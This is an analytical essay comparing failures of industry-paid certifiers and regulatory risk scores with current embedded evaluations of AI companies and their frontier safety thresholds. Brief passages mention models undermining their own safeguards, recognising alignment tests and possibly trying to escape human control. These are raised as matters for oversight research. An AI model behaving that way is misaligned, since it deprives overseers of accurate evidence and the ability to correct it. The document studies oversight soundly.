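In the market for mortgage securities, rating agencies depended even more on their clients because a few investment banks arranged most of the deals. A bank could show one deal to several agencies and hire the one that offered the best rating. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) found that Moody's rated nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities triple-A between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83% of those it had rated triple-A in 2006.

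Those downgrades do not prove bias, because most forecasters also failed to foresee how far house prices would fall. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) provides stronger evidence of bias. It covers 916 collateralised debt obligations, which are pools of debt divided into slices so that holders of the top slice get paid first. A leading agency often let the triple-A slice be larger than the size its main model calculated. It made the biggest adjustments to deals for which the model calculated the smallest triple-A slices, and those deals later suffered worse downgrades. An honest mistake in the model cannot explain why the agency departed from it in its clients' favour.

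In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to new securities of this kind. The final law required only a study of the idea, and issuers still generally choose and pay their agencies.

### Breast implants and announced visits

A certifier can also fail because it sees only what the firm shows it. Before selling a higher-risk medical device in the European Union, a manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to check products against EU law. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body.

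Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, used the German certifier TÜV Rheinland. For years PIP filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel specified in its approved documents. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then several hundred thousand women worldwide had received PIP implants.

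TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between November 1998 and November 2008 and announced every visit. It never examined PIP's business records or had the implants tested. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that he had ordered staff to hide the evidence before the certifier arrived.

Nobody has shown that TÜV Rheinland was lenient because PIP paid it, and it described itself as a victim of the fraud. In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, although they had to act on signs that a device broke the rules. A Paris appeal court nevertheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. The PIP case is therefore better evidence against predictable visits and narrow access than against fees. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices requires a surprise audit at least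 once every five years, but manufacturers still choose their notified body.

The EU AI Act adopts the existing system of notified bodies and the CE mark (the label that declares a product compliant), but it rarely requires outside certification. AI in a medical device goes through the checks that already apply to the device. For most stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, the provider assesses its own compliance. The main exception is biometric systems, which need a notified body if the provider has not fully applied the EU's technical standards. Notified bodies have no role in overseeing general-purpose models, which the AI Office supervises. The Act thus repeats the PIP arrangement only in a limited area, and in most other areas no outsider has to check a system before it goes on sale.

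### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that a regulator can fix this weakness comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Under a court-ordered scheme dating from 1996, plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire an outside auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the board to test a different arrangement over two years, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

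The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to a treatment group. The other 240 went on choosing and paying their own auditors. For the treatment plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common pool, set high enough to cover proper measurements. Independent technical staff re-measured a random sample of the readings soon after the auditors left. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched these re-checks.

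Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of the control plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but re-checks found that 59% did. Many of the reported readings were just under the limit, which suggests that auditors chose a passing figure instead of measuring. Across all pollutants, 29% of the control group's readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

Auditors of plants in the treatment group were 80% less likely to falsely report compliance, which would cut the rate from 29% to about 6%. Some auditing firms worked for both groups at the same time, and they reported more truthfully about their plants in the treatment group. Incentives therefore explain the false reports better than the auditors' character does.

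Treatment plants also polluted less than control plants, by 0.21 standard deviations. If emissions followed a bell curve, the average treatment plant would be cleaner than about 58% of control plants. The worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator, cut their emissions most.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much random assignment would achieve without the re-checks or the fixed fee. It also had advantages that other fields may lack. Two competent engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar results, Gujarat had many qualified auditors, and the board could punish plants. The board was persuaded and introduced random assignment in 2015.

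### The terms that AI companies offer

Outside assessors of AI used to mostly test finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do harm inside the company long before release, and too shallow, because much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model cannot reveal. Apollo, which tests models for hidden misbehaviour, argues that pre-release tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development.

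Companies began to give assessors more access in 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. In September, after the Hugging Face incident, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI each promised assessors "employee-like" access.

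On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff had started work on those terms. METR sent a team of six, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplied their equipment and workspace. A month later, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most complete account of OpenAI's terms.

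Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before the standards they could audit against are ready.

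| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR takes no payment but used free computing | Employee-like, on site | Yes. Anthropic cannot veto a report but can redact non-public information |
| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI, which also approves Transluce's individual staff | Transluce takes no payment, and OpenAI covers computing costs | Limited to agreed models, records and staff | Yes. OpenAI can request redactions and delays |
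| White House accord | The company | The company, if it hires in the usual way | Unclear in early December 2026 | Unclear in early December 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | The company | The company, in practice | Enough to evaluate the model | The company gives available outside reports to the AI Office, subject to confidentiality |
| California and New York | The company, if it uses an assessor | The company's choice | The company's choice | The company must describe its use of outside assessors |

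The EU Code comes closest to requiring outside evaluation. Companies that sign it must use qualified independent evaluators for their most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or an early search finds nobody suitable. California and New York do not require audits. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required annual audits. Ziosi and others write in the Carnegie Endowment's guide to SB 53 that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

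In every arrangement in the table, the company chooses its assessor, which is the first thing the Gujarat experiment changed. METR and Transluce refuse payment, which is an improvement on the rating agencies because neither loses a fee if it criticises the company it assesses. But an organisation that studies the most advanced models needs access to the companies that build them, and a company can decline to invite it back. Transluce's pilot lasts only six weeks, and the terms of the broader assessment planned for early 2027 are not yet final. OpenAI could therefore reward or punish Transluce by granting or refusing further access, whether or not it ever would.

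### What METR published about Anthropic

METR's first embedded assessment at Anthropic, which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, is the best available test of whether an embedded assessor will contradict its host. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October and included about fifteen interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times that earlier rate.

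A doubling mattered because Anthropic's framework has a threshold for models that could compress two years of progress into one. In August the company had publicly reported that AI had sped up its research, but by less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR could also read a private version of the report, in which Anthropic was less certain. The central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said an overall speed-up above two seemed plausible. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

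Anthropic's public statement was more reassuring than its private reasoning, though not false. METR exposed the difference and also disagreed with the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By publishing this disagreement, METR showed that it did not simply approve whatever its host wrote.

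The public still cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Anthropic had more power over an earlier type of review but used it less. It could have vetoed or redacted any passage of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's assessment of another part of the August report, and could have blocked its publication entirely. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments. The later agreement removed the veto, as *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) notes,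 but the resulting report lost far more evidence. The most likely reason is that deeper access gave METR more confidential information to report. Readers therefore can't infer much from a formal right to publish about how much they will be able to verify.

### Approved interviews at OpenAI

OpenAI's assessors work under tighter limits. The largest disclosed team is Apollo Research's, with six people for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). The team will examine whether OpenAI's training encourages models to undermine their own safeguards, and whether anyone would notice if they did.

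NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo can speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, and must bring in OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches its team. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She argued that interviews help assessors find what they have missed. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for embedded assessment, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

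Evaluators may also find it hard to publish what employees tell them. Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), bar the team from publishing information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

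Transluce faces a broader restriction. It will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. One of Apollo's main arguments for embedded assessment is that models can cause harm before release, so the rule withholds from the public some findings that outsiders could not get any other way. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's complete findings and can also hear disputes about access. The committee may be independent of OpenAI's managers, but it is not a public authority.

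The assessors have different purposes as well as different terms. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers so they can make improvements. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An assessor has an unusually large conflict of interest if the company it assesses might buy it, though refusing such a sum is some evidence of independence.

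### Which limits resemble the older failures

Companies have given sensible reasons for their limits. Anthropic says that some information about its safety work could help malicious people, and that other details, such as those about training and computing power, are commercially sensitive. The security concern is real, as METR (2026) showed when it disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information but called the incidents near-misses.

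Security is a good reason to make assessors work at the company, on its machines. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* lists stronger security as an advantage of embedding them. Having assessors on site every day also makes it harder for the company to prepare for an inspection the way PIP did. Security is a much weaker reason to let the company decide which employees an assessor may meet.

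Of these limits, the list of approved interviewees most resembles the PIP case. PIP controlled what its certifier saw, while people inside the factory knew about the silicone. An AI company could leave an important witness off the list without meaning to hide anything, because the managers who wrote it did not know what that person had noticed. Requiring the assessor to involve the company when an unapproved employee comes forward may also discourage the employees with the most worrying information.

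Trade secrets justify keeping evidence from competitors, but not necessarily from public officials. The British Parliament's business committee requested METR's unredacted report, and White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. She said the missing material could speed up other developers and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Gujarat's auditors reported to a regulator that could act on their figures, whereas in the embedded assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI, the company decides whether any public body receives the full evidence.

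The shortage of qualified assessors is harder to solve. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in building capacity over five years. It also acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. By Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator should neither hold equity in the company nor depend on it financially or operationally. Unlike METR, a non-profit, Accenture makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it may hesitate to publish a finding that frightens its other clients.

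People in a small field also know each other. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not, because METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and close personal connections to the industry. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges points out that accountants would have to withdraw from an audit over some relationships of this kind. OpenAI's protocols at least include conflict disclosure and cooling-off periods, which address the worry that assessors will be looking for a job at the company they assess.

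AI companies therefore have the design that failed elsewhere, because they choose their assessors and control what those assessors see. The assessors' incentives are similar too, although an assessor who takes no fee has less to lose. There is no documented case of an embedded assessor giving an AI company false reassurance, and METR's disagreement with Anthropic is evidence against the concern. The risk still exists, and it will grow if the auditors hired under the White House accord are ordinary contractors who need to win the next contract.

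Only part of Gujarat's remedy would transfer to frontier AI. Companies could pay into a common pool, and a public body could randomly assign assessors from an approved list and receive their full reports. A second team could repeat a random sample of the first team's tests on the same version of the model. Random assignment would make little difference at first, because so few organisations can do the assessments.

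Re-checking faces a more basic difficulty, which Cotra (2026) raises in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* as an objection to the terms "auditing" and "verifying". Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control, and companies rarely make claims precise enough to prove false. Two engineers at a chimney in Surat can compare readings in the same units, but two teams that disagree about a model may both have done competent work, which lets a company favor the team with the more comforting findings.

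## Risk scores that fail to predict failures

An assessor with nothing to gain from a low risk score can still score a firm incorrectly. If a regulator's predictions are poor, its inspectors spend their time at the wrong firms, even when everyone has followed the procedure honestly.

### Hospital scores and hospital inspections

After the Mid Staffordshire inquiry called for closer monitoring of risk, the Care Quality Commission, which had replaced the Healthcare Commission, introduced a statistical tool called Intelligent Monitoring in 2013. It used about 150 indicators for each hospital trust, such as death rates, waiting times, staff surveys and reports from whistle-blowers. Each indicator earned 0 points for no evidence of risk, 1 for risk and 2 for elevated risk:

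risk score = total points ÷ (2 × number of indicators)

A trust with 15 points on 150 indicators therefore scored 5%. The Commission sorted trusts into six bands and put those scoring 7% or more in the riskiest one.

*Intelligent Monitoring?* (Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues, 2016) tested whether these scores predicted what inspectors would find. The test was possible because the Commission had promised to inspect every trust by July 2016 whatever its score, so inspectors also visited trusts that looked safe. The study covered 103 inspections of 90 trusts and compared the latest score before each visit with the rating a large specialist team then gave.

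| Score before the inspection | Good or outstanding | Requires improvement or inadequate |
|---|---|---|
| High risk (top three bands) | 11 | 39 |
| Low risk (bottom three bands) | 10 | 43 |

The tool was right in 49 of 103 cases, or 47.6%. Inspectors found poor performance at 78% of the high-risk trusts and 81% of the low-risk ones. Predicting that every trust was performing poorly would have been right 80% of the time.

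The scores were a little better at identifying the worst trusts. Of the 27 cases in the top band, 6 received the lowest rating, inadequate, compared with 7 of the other 76. But that difference could be due to chance, and a regulator that inspected only the top band would have missed more than half of the inadequate trusts.

Griffiths and colleagues could not tell why the tool failed. It gave every indicator equal weight, which may have obscured the useful ones, and a figure for a whole trust can hide one bad ward. The inspectors' ratings may have been unreliable or measured something different from the tool. The Commission may also have used private tips to bring forward visits to bad trusts with low risk scores, which would make the tool look worse than it was. An earlier tool, used by the Healthcare Commission, had shown some promise, so the study does not establish that all statistical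 targeting fails.

King's College London's *Improving big data to identify failing hospitals* reports that the Commission responded by checking which indicators were most closely related to its ratings and using what it learned to build a new system, Insight. Another study, *Wisdom of patients*, combined patients' online comments into a single score and found that it was positively associated with the results of 456 inspections.

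### Northern Rock

Northern Rock was a British mortgage bank that borrowed heavily from financial markets instead of relying on savers' deposits. When those markets froze in August 2007, it could not replace its funding. In September its customers queued to withdraw their money. The Treasury Committee's *Fifth Report* calls this the first run on a UK bank's retail deposits since Victorian times.

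The Financial Services Authority classed Northern Rock as a high-impact firm, meaning its failure would do great damage. But the authority's chief executive, Hector Sants, later told Members of Parliament that it had wrongly thought the bank was very unlikely to get into trouble, according to Professional Adviser's *FSA criticised over Northern Rock crisis*.

The authority's internal auditors published a summary of their own review in March 2008. *FSA's many failings* (Pollock, 2008) reports that the bank's supervisors had proposed a full review every two years, but in February 2006 their managers decided on one every three years. After that, the supervisors held only one set of meetings with the bank's management, in April 2007, before the crisis.

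The authority did not require supervisors to analyse the bank's finances in detail. The auditors thought a detailed analysis might have revealed the bank's plan to grow fast on market funding. Because the authority had estimated the bank's risk to be low, supervisors visited less often and had fewer chances to discover that the estimate was wrong.

Northern Rock is weaker evidence against risk scoring than the hospital study, because the authority also failed to follow its own procedures. *The blame game* (Moore, 2008) described the audit's findings as a catalogue of basic errors. Supervisors did not record key meetings or enter the bank's growing risks in the authority's database, and the auditors said the bank had received much less supervision than other large banks. Political pressure for light regulation also contributed. A main recommendation of the audit was to review high-impact firms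 every year, which would make the timing of a review depend less on whether anyone expects the firm to fail.

### Supervisors who rate firms too kindly

Experienced staff do not always judge risk better than a formula does. Black and Baldwin report that some regulators compared their supervisors' old assessments with later events, a method called back-testing, and found that the supervisors had routinely overrated the quality of firms' management and controls by about 30%.

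Suppose a firm's business carries 100 units of risk and its controls remove 50. A supervisor who overrates the controls by 30% thinks they remove 65, and so records 35 units of remaining risk instead of 50. At a better firm, whose controls remove 70, the same supervisor thinks they remove 91 and records 9 units instead of 30. The error therefore distorts the score most at firms that look well run, which the regulator is also least likely to visit. In the case Black and Baldwin describe, the regulator changed the weight it gave to ratings of controls to allow for this bias.

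### When few firms fail

Even a fairly accurate tool produces many false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose 5 of 100 firms will fail next year, and a tool is right 80% of the time both for firms that will fail and for firms that won't. It flags 80% of the 5 failing firms and, wrongly, 20% of the 95 sound ones:

firms flagged = (80% × 5) + (20% × 95) = 4 + 19 = 23

Only 4 of the 23 flagged firms, about 17%, will fail. The tool rates the other 77 as safe, but one of them will also fail.

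Such a tool is still useful, because a regulator can catch four failures out of five by inspecting 23 firms instead of 100. It is much harder to use when failures are rarer. If only 5 firms in 1,000 will fail, the same tool flags 203 firms, of which 4 will fail. An inspector who works through those 203 in random order will probably find no failing firm among the first 30, and may reasonably start to doubt the list.

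The share of correct predictions can also mislead. In the first example, a tool that rated every firm safe would be right 95% of the time but identify none of the unsafe ones. In English hospitals, by contrast, four-fifths of the inspections found poor performance, so the Commission had little to gain from choosing where to inspect.

### Random visits and back-tests

A risk score covers only the dangers its designers thought of. Scholars of regulation call the habit of overlooking dangers outside a framework "model myopia". In June 2007 the Financial Services Authority allowed Northern Rock to use its own risk models under Basel II. The models estimated whether borrowers would repay their mortgages, and most borrowers would. The bank expected its capital requirement to fall and raised its dividend in July. A run on the bank began seven weeks later because of its funding, which Basel II's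 capital formula did not measure.

One remedy is to inspect some firms at random. Griffiths and colleagues suggested that the Care Quality Commission could choose trusts this way or keep inspecting all of them in turn, even if a shortage of money made the visits less frequent. But a few random visits are unlikely to catch any particular failure. In the example of 100 firms, a regulator that visits 10 of the 77 supposedly safe firms at random has a 13% chance of finding the one that will fail.

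Random visits are more valuable as a check on the scores. If the Commission had visited 10 of the 53 low-risk cases at random, it could have expected to find about 8 performing poorly, enough to show that a low-risk score was very weak evidence of good performance. Similarly, the American tax authority audits a random sample of returns and uses the results to improve the formula that selects other returns for audit. An inspector who is not looking for a predicted problem may also notice one that the framework does not list.

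Back-testing requires a regulator to keep its old predictions and wait for results. Banking has a standard back-test for trading losses. A bank that uses its own model must estimate each day the loss it expects to exceed on only one day in 100. Over 250 trading days, its losses should therefore exceed the estimate two or three times. If they exceed it ten or more times, supervisors presume the model is wrong and raise the multiplier in the bank's capital requirement by a third.

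This works because markets produce about 250 results a year. Black and Baldwin point out that results are much harder to interpret when the regulator is trying to prevent something rare. A year without a salmonella outbreak might reflect good inspection, pressure from retailers, the food companies' own efforts or luck.

### Biology tests and a real laboratory

In a frontier safety framework, capability tests serve as the risk score. A high score on a biology test, for example, predicts harm only if the model can also help a real person in a laboratory, and if someone who wants to hurt people uses that help and succeeds. The quickest tests measure only how well the model answers questions.

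Models do very well on such tests. The Virology Capabilities Test, published in April 2025 and now used by some developers, covers practical problems in virus research. OpenAI's o3 answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialities.

Anthropic also ran a trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. The system card for Claude 4, the test results Anthropic published with the model in May 2025, gives average scores of 25% for participants who had only the internet and 63% for those who also had Claude Opus 4.

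Hong and colleagues (2026) tested the question in a laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models on tasks that together represent the main steps of producing a virus from genetic material. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group, which was not a significant difference. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but chance could explain those gaps too. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

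The two ratios are only loosely comparable, because writing a plan and growing cells are different tasks. Still, the trial is good evidence that written tests exaggerated how much the models of mid-2025 could help a beginner in practice. It doesn't rule out some help, because so few people in either group finished and the plausible range includes a doubling. It also provides little evidence about trained biologists, or about the much stronger models that companies have released since.

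If the 2025 tests were misleading, they overstated the risk, and Anthropic's early activation of its ASL-3 safeguards may have been a false alarm. Such a false alarm costs some money and blocks some legitimate research questions, while a missed danger could kill many people, so a company can reasonably accept many false alarms to avoid one miss.

Missing a dangerous ability matters more at Anthropic's higher biology threshold, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons, than at the lower one, which concerns known weapons. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold. It had already treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower one. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's judgement but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. No one can settle that doubt by comparing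 the tests with real cases, because there is no known case of anyone using AI to make a novel weapon.

### Tests that models outgrow

A hard test can show that a model's abilities fall below a certain level only while the model still fails it. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, written by a METR staff member in a personal capacity, gives the example of GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. GPQA was extremely challenging for AI in early 2024, but models had largely mastered it scarcely a year later. Once a model passes nearly everything on a test, the results can't show whether it is slightly or vastly better than the test requires.

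METR's best-known measure is the "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a 20 November update to METR's evidence, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded that the abilities relevant to automating AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

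The update added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged clearly useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Such tasks are closer to what researchers do, but they have no answer key, so people must grade them and may disagree.

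Two outside checks suggest that the growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than their level, but a capability threshold usually depends on the level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis. The horizons themselves, however, depend on estimates of how long people need for each task, and a systematic error in those estimates could move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured horizon of 20 hours could then really be about 9 hours or 46.

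Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so moving from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A company that set its warning level by counting doublings of the time horizon could misjudge how close a model was to reaching it.

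Benchmarks can also exaggerate what models do in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The extrapolated length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. This counts more against the extrapolations, which convert scores on one index into another, than against METR's own measurements. Models may also behave differently when tested, and METR's *Notes* reported in November 2026 that recent models can increasingly recognise tests of their alignment.

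Even people with good access to the evidence can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic wrote in its stock-market listing prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically faster AI progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's assessment of the company that it had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity and had not seen the redacted evidence. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it.

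### Thresholds without probabilities

A framework turns uncertain evidence of this kind into a yes or a no. Companies rarely say how often their tests would give the wrong answer, so a statement that a model is below a threshold can imply more confidence than the methods allow. Apollo Research's *We need a Science of Evals* (2024) made a version of this criticism, arguing that AI testing was too immature to be relied on as much as companies and governments wanted. The criticism applies less well to some of what companies publish alongside their frameworks. Anthropic, for example, has described some of its evidence as ambiguous and subjective.

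Defenders of capability thresholds reply that these thresholds are meant to spare companies from estimating probabilities nobody knows. Risk thresholds, by contrast, limit how likely and how severe a harm may be. A company using one would have to estimate, for instance, the yearly chance that its model contributes to a mass-casualty attack. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that, because such estimates are unreliable, companies base decisions mainly on capability thresholds and use risk thresholds to help decide where to set the capability thresholds.

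This is a good reason not to invent a figure for the chance of an attack, but a company should still estimate the chance that its own test is wrong, which is easier. It can measure how often its testers miss an ability that another team later finds in the same model, without knowing how many people want to build a weapon.

### Back-testing a frontier safety framework

A company that wanted to back-test its framework would record each judgement when it made it, with the evidence and a prediction that could turn out false. It might predict that novices using a certain model will complete a laboratory procedure no more often than novices without it. A year later, a different team would retest the model using the best methods then available, and examine incident reports and records of how people had used it. The company would then publish its misses and false alarms and adjust its tests.

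Safeguards complicate the comparison. If filters block dangerous requests, a year without attacks does not show that the original warning was false, so the second team would have to test a version without filters. Cyberattacks are common enough to provide some results within months, but for biological weapons a company would have to rely on substitutes such as laboratory trials. Random inspection could also help if outside assessors used their own methods to test a random sample of the models a company had rated below its thresholds.

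No AI company appears to have published a back-test like this. Anthropic's review of its first year came closest, but the company did not publish how much the techniques missing from its tests had changed the results. The trial by Hong and colleagues partly served as an outside back-test of the 2025 biology tests, and it suggested that their results were exaggerated. Companies depend on their tests much as regulators depend on risk scores, but have even fewer results to check them against. This weakness is a current risk, although there is no documented case of a company in good faith placing a model below a threshold that the model had crossed.

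Even a clean record would be weak evidence at first. Suppose a company judged 20 models to be below a threshold and later checks found no mistakes. Its true error rate could still be as high as 14%, because a company that is wrong 14% of the time has about a 5% chance (0.86^20) of making 20 correct judgements in a row. With 200 correct judgements, that upper limit falls to 1.5%. No single company makes that many judgements in a few years, and companies cannot simply pool their records while each defines its thresholds differently.

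## Dangers below the threshold and across the whole system

Even accurate risk scores create a problem, because regulators use them to decide where to stop looking. Most regulated sites score low, and regulators withdraw inspectors from these sites first. Few people are then left to measure the harm these sites do, even if it is on the regulator's list and easy to count.

### Low risks that do not stay low

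Black and Baldwin (2012), in *When risk-based regulation aims low*, examined this problem with the environmental regulators of England and Wales, Northern Ireland, Scotland and Ireland. In practice, they write, "low risk" means low priority, and an agency's own needs can affect which sites or firms it rates that way. Some agencies limit the number of sites they rate high-risk to what their staff can handle. Where firms rated riskier pay higher fees, an agency short of money has a reason to raise firms' risk ratings.

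A low score can become wrong because the risk itself grows, as when waste starts to pile up at a site that used to move it on quickly. It can also become wrong because the controls it depends on stop working. A power station can count as low risk because of its engineered safety systems, even though an accident there would be serious, but that score is no longer accurate if its managers become complacent.

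A regulator can also score every small risk correctly and still miss the large risk they add up to. Thousands of farmers may each wash a little effluent from a milking parlour into the same river. The regulator would find a very low risk if it scored each farm separately, but a huge one if it scored the activity as a whole. Black and Baldwin call this choice "bundling".

In 2018 a government review led by Glenys Stacey found that the Environment Agency inspected so few farms in England that each could expect a visit about once in 200 years. Yet run-off from farmland was one of the main reasons English rivers were in poor condition.

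Black and Baldwin cite evidence that longer gaps between inspections have little or no effect on how quickly firms stop complying. This is reassuring about stable risks but not about harms that accumulate, since a river can become polluted even when every farmer obeys the rules. Officials in the four agencies thought they were generally good at noticing when risks changed, but they relied mainly on inspections and regular reports, and the government's drive to reduce burdens on business was making this harder.

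One cheap remedy is a short set of binding rules for everyone who carries out an activity, without requiring permits or many inspections. Scotland has used such rules for farm run-off since 2008, including a limit on how close to a river farmers may spread fertiliser.

Risk scores can also misdirect money when they are accurate. In their 2010 article, Black and Baldwin imagined a regulator with £5,000 to spend on one of two firms. The money would remove 20 units of risk at the higher-scoring firm and 60 at the lower-scoring one. A regulator that follows the scores would spend it at the higher-scoring firm and remove a third as much risk as it could have. It therefore needs to know how much risk its intervention would remove, as well as how much risk each firm poses.

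### Banks that looked safe one at a time

Before 2008, financial supervisors assessed risk one firm at a time. They examined each bank's loans, capital and managers, and many banks looked sound. But the banks held similar mortgage securities, borrowed from the same short-term markets and bought insurance from the same companies.

Suppose ten banks each have 4 million of capital and 40 million of the same bond. If one bank sells its holding, the price falls by 1% and each of the others loses 0.4 million. If all ten need cash and sell in the same week, the price falls by 10% and each loses 4 million, which is all its capital. A supervisor who asks only what would happen if one bank had to sell will find the 0.4 million loss and miss the larger one.

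Insurance against losses had the same flaw. A bank that bought protection on its mortgage securities from AIG, an American insurer, appeared to have removed the risk, but many other banks had done the same and AIG could not pay them all. The American government eventually committed $182 billion to keep AIG going. The Turner Review (2009), the Financial Services Authority's own account of the crisis, accepted that supervisors had focused too much on individual institutions and too little on the system.

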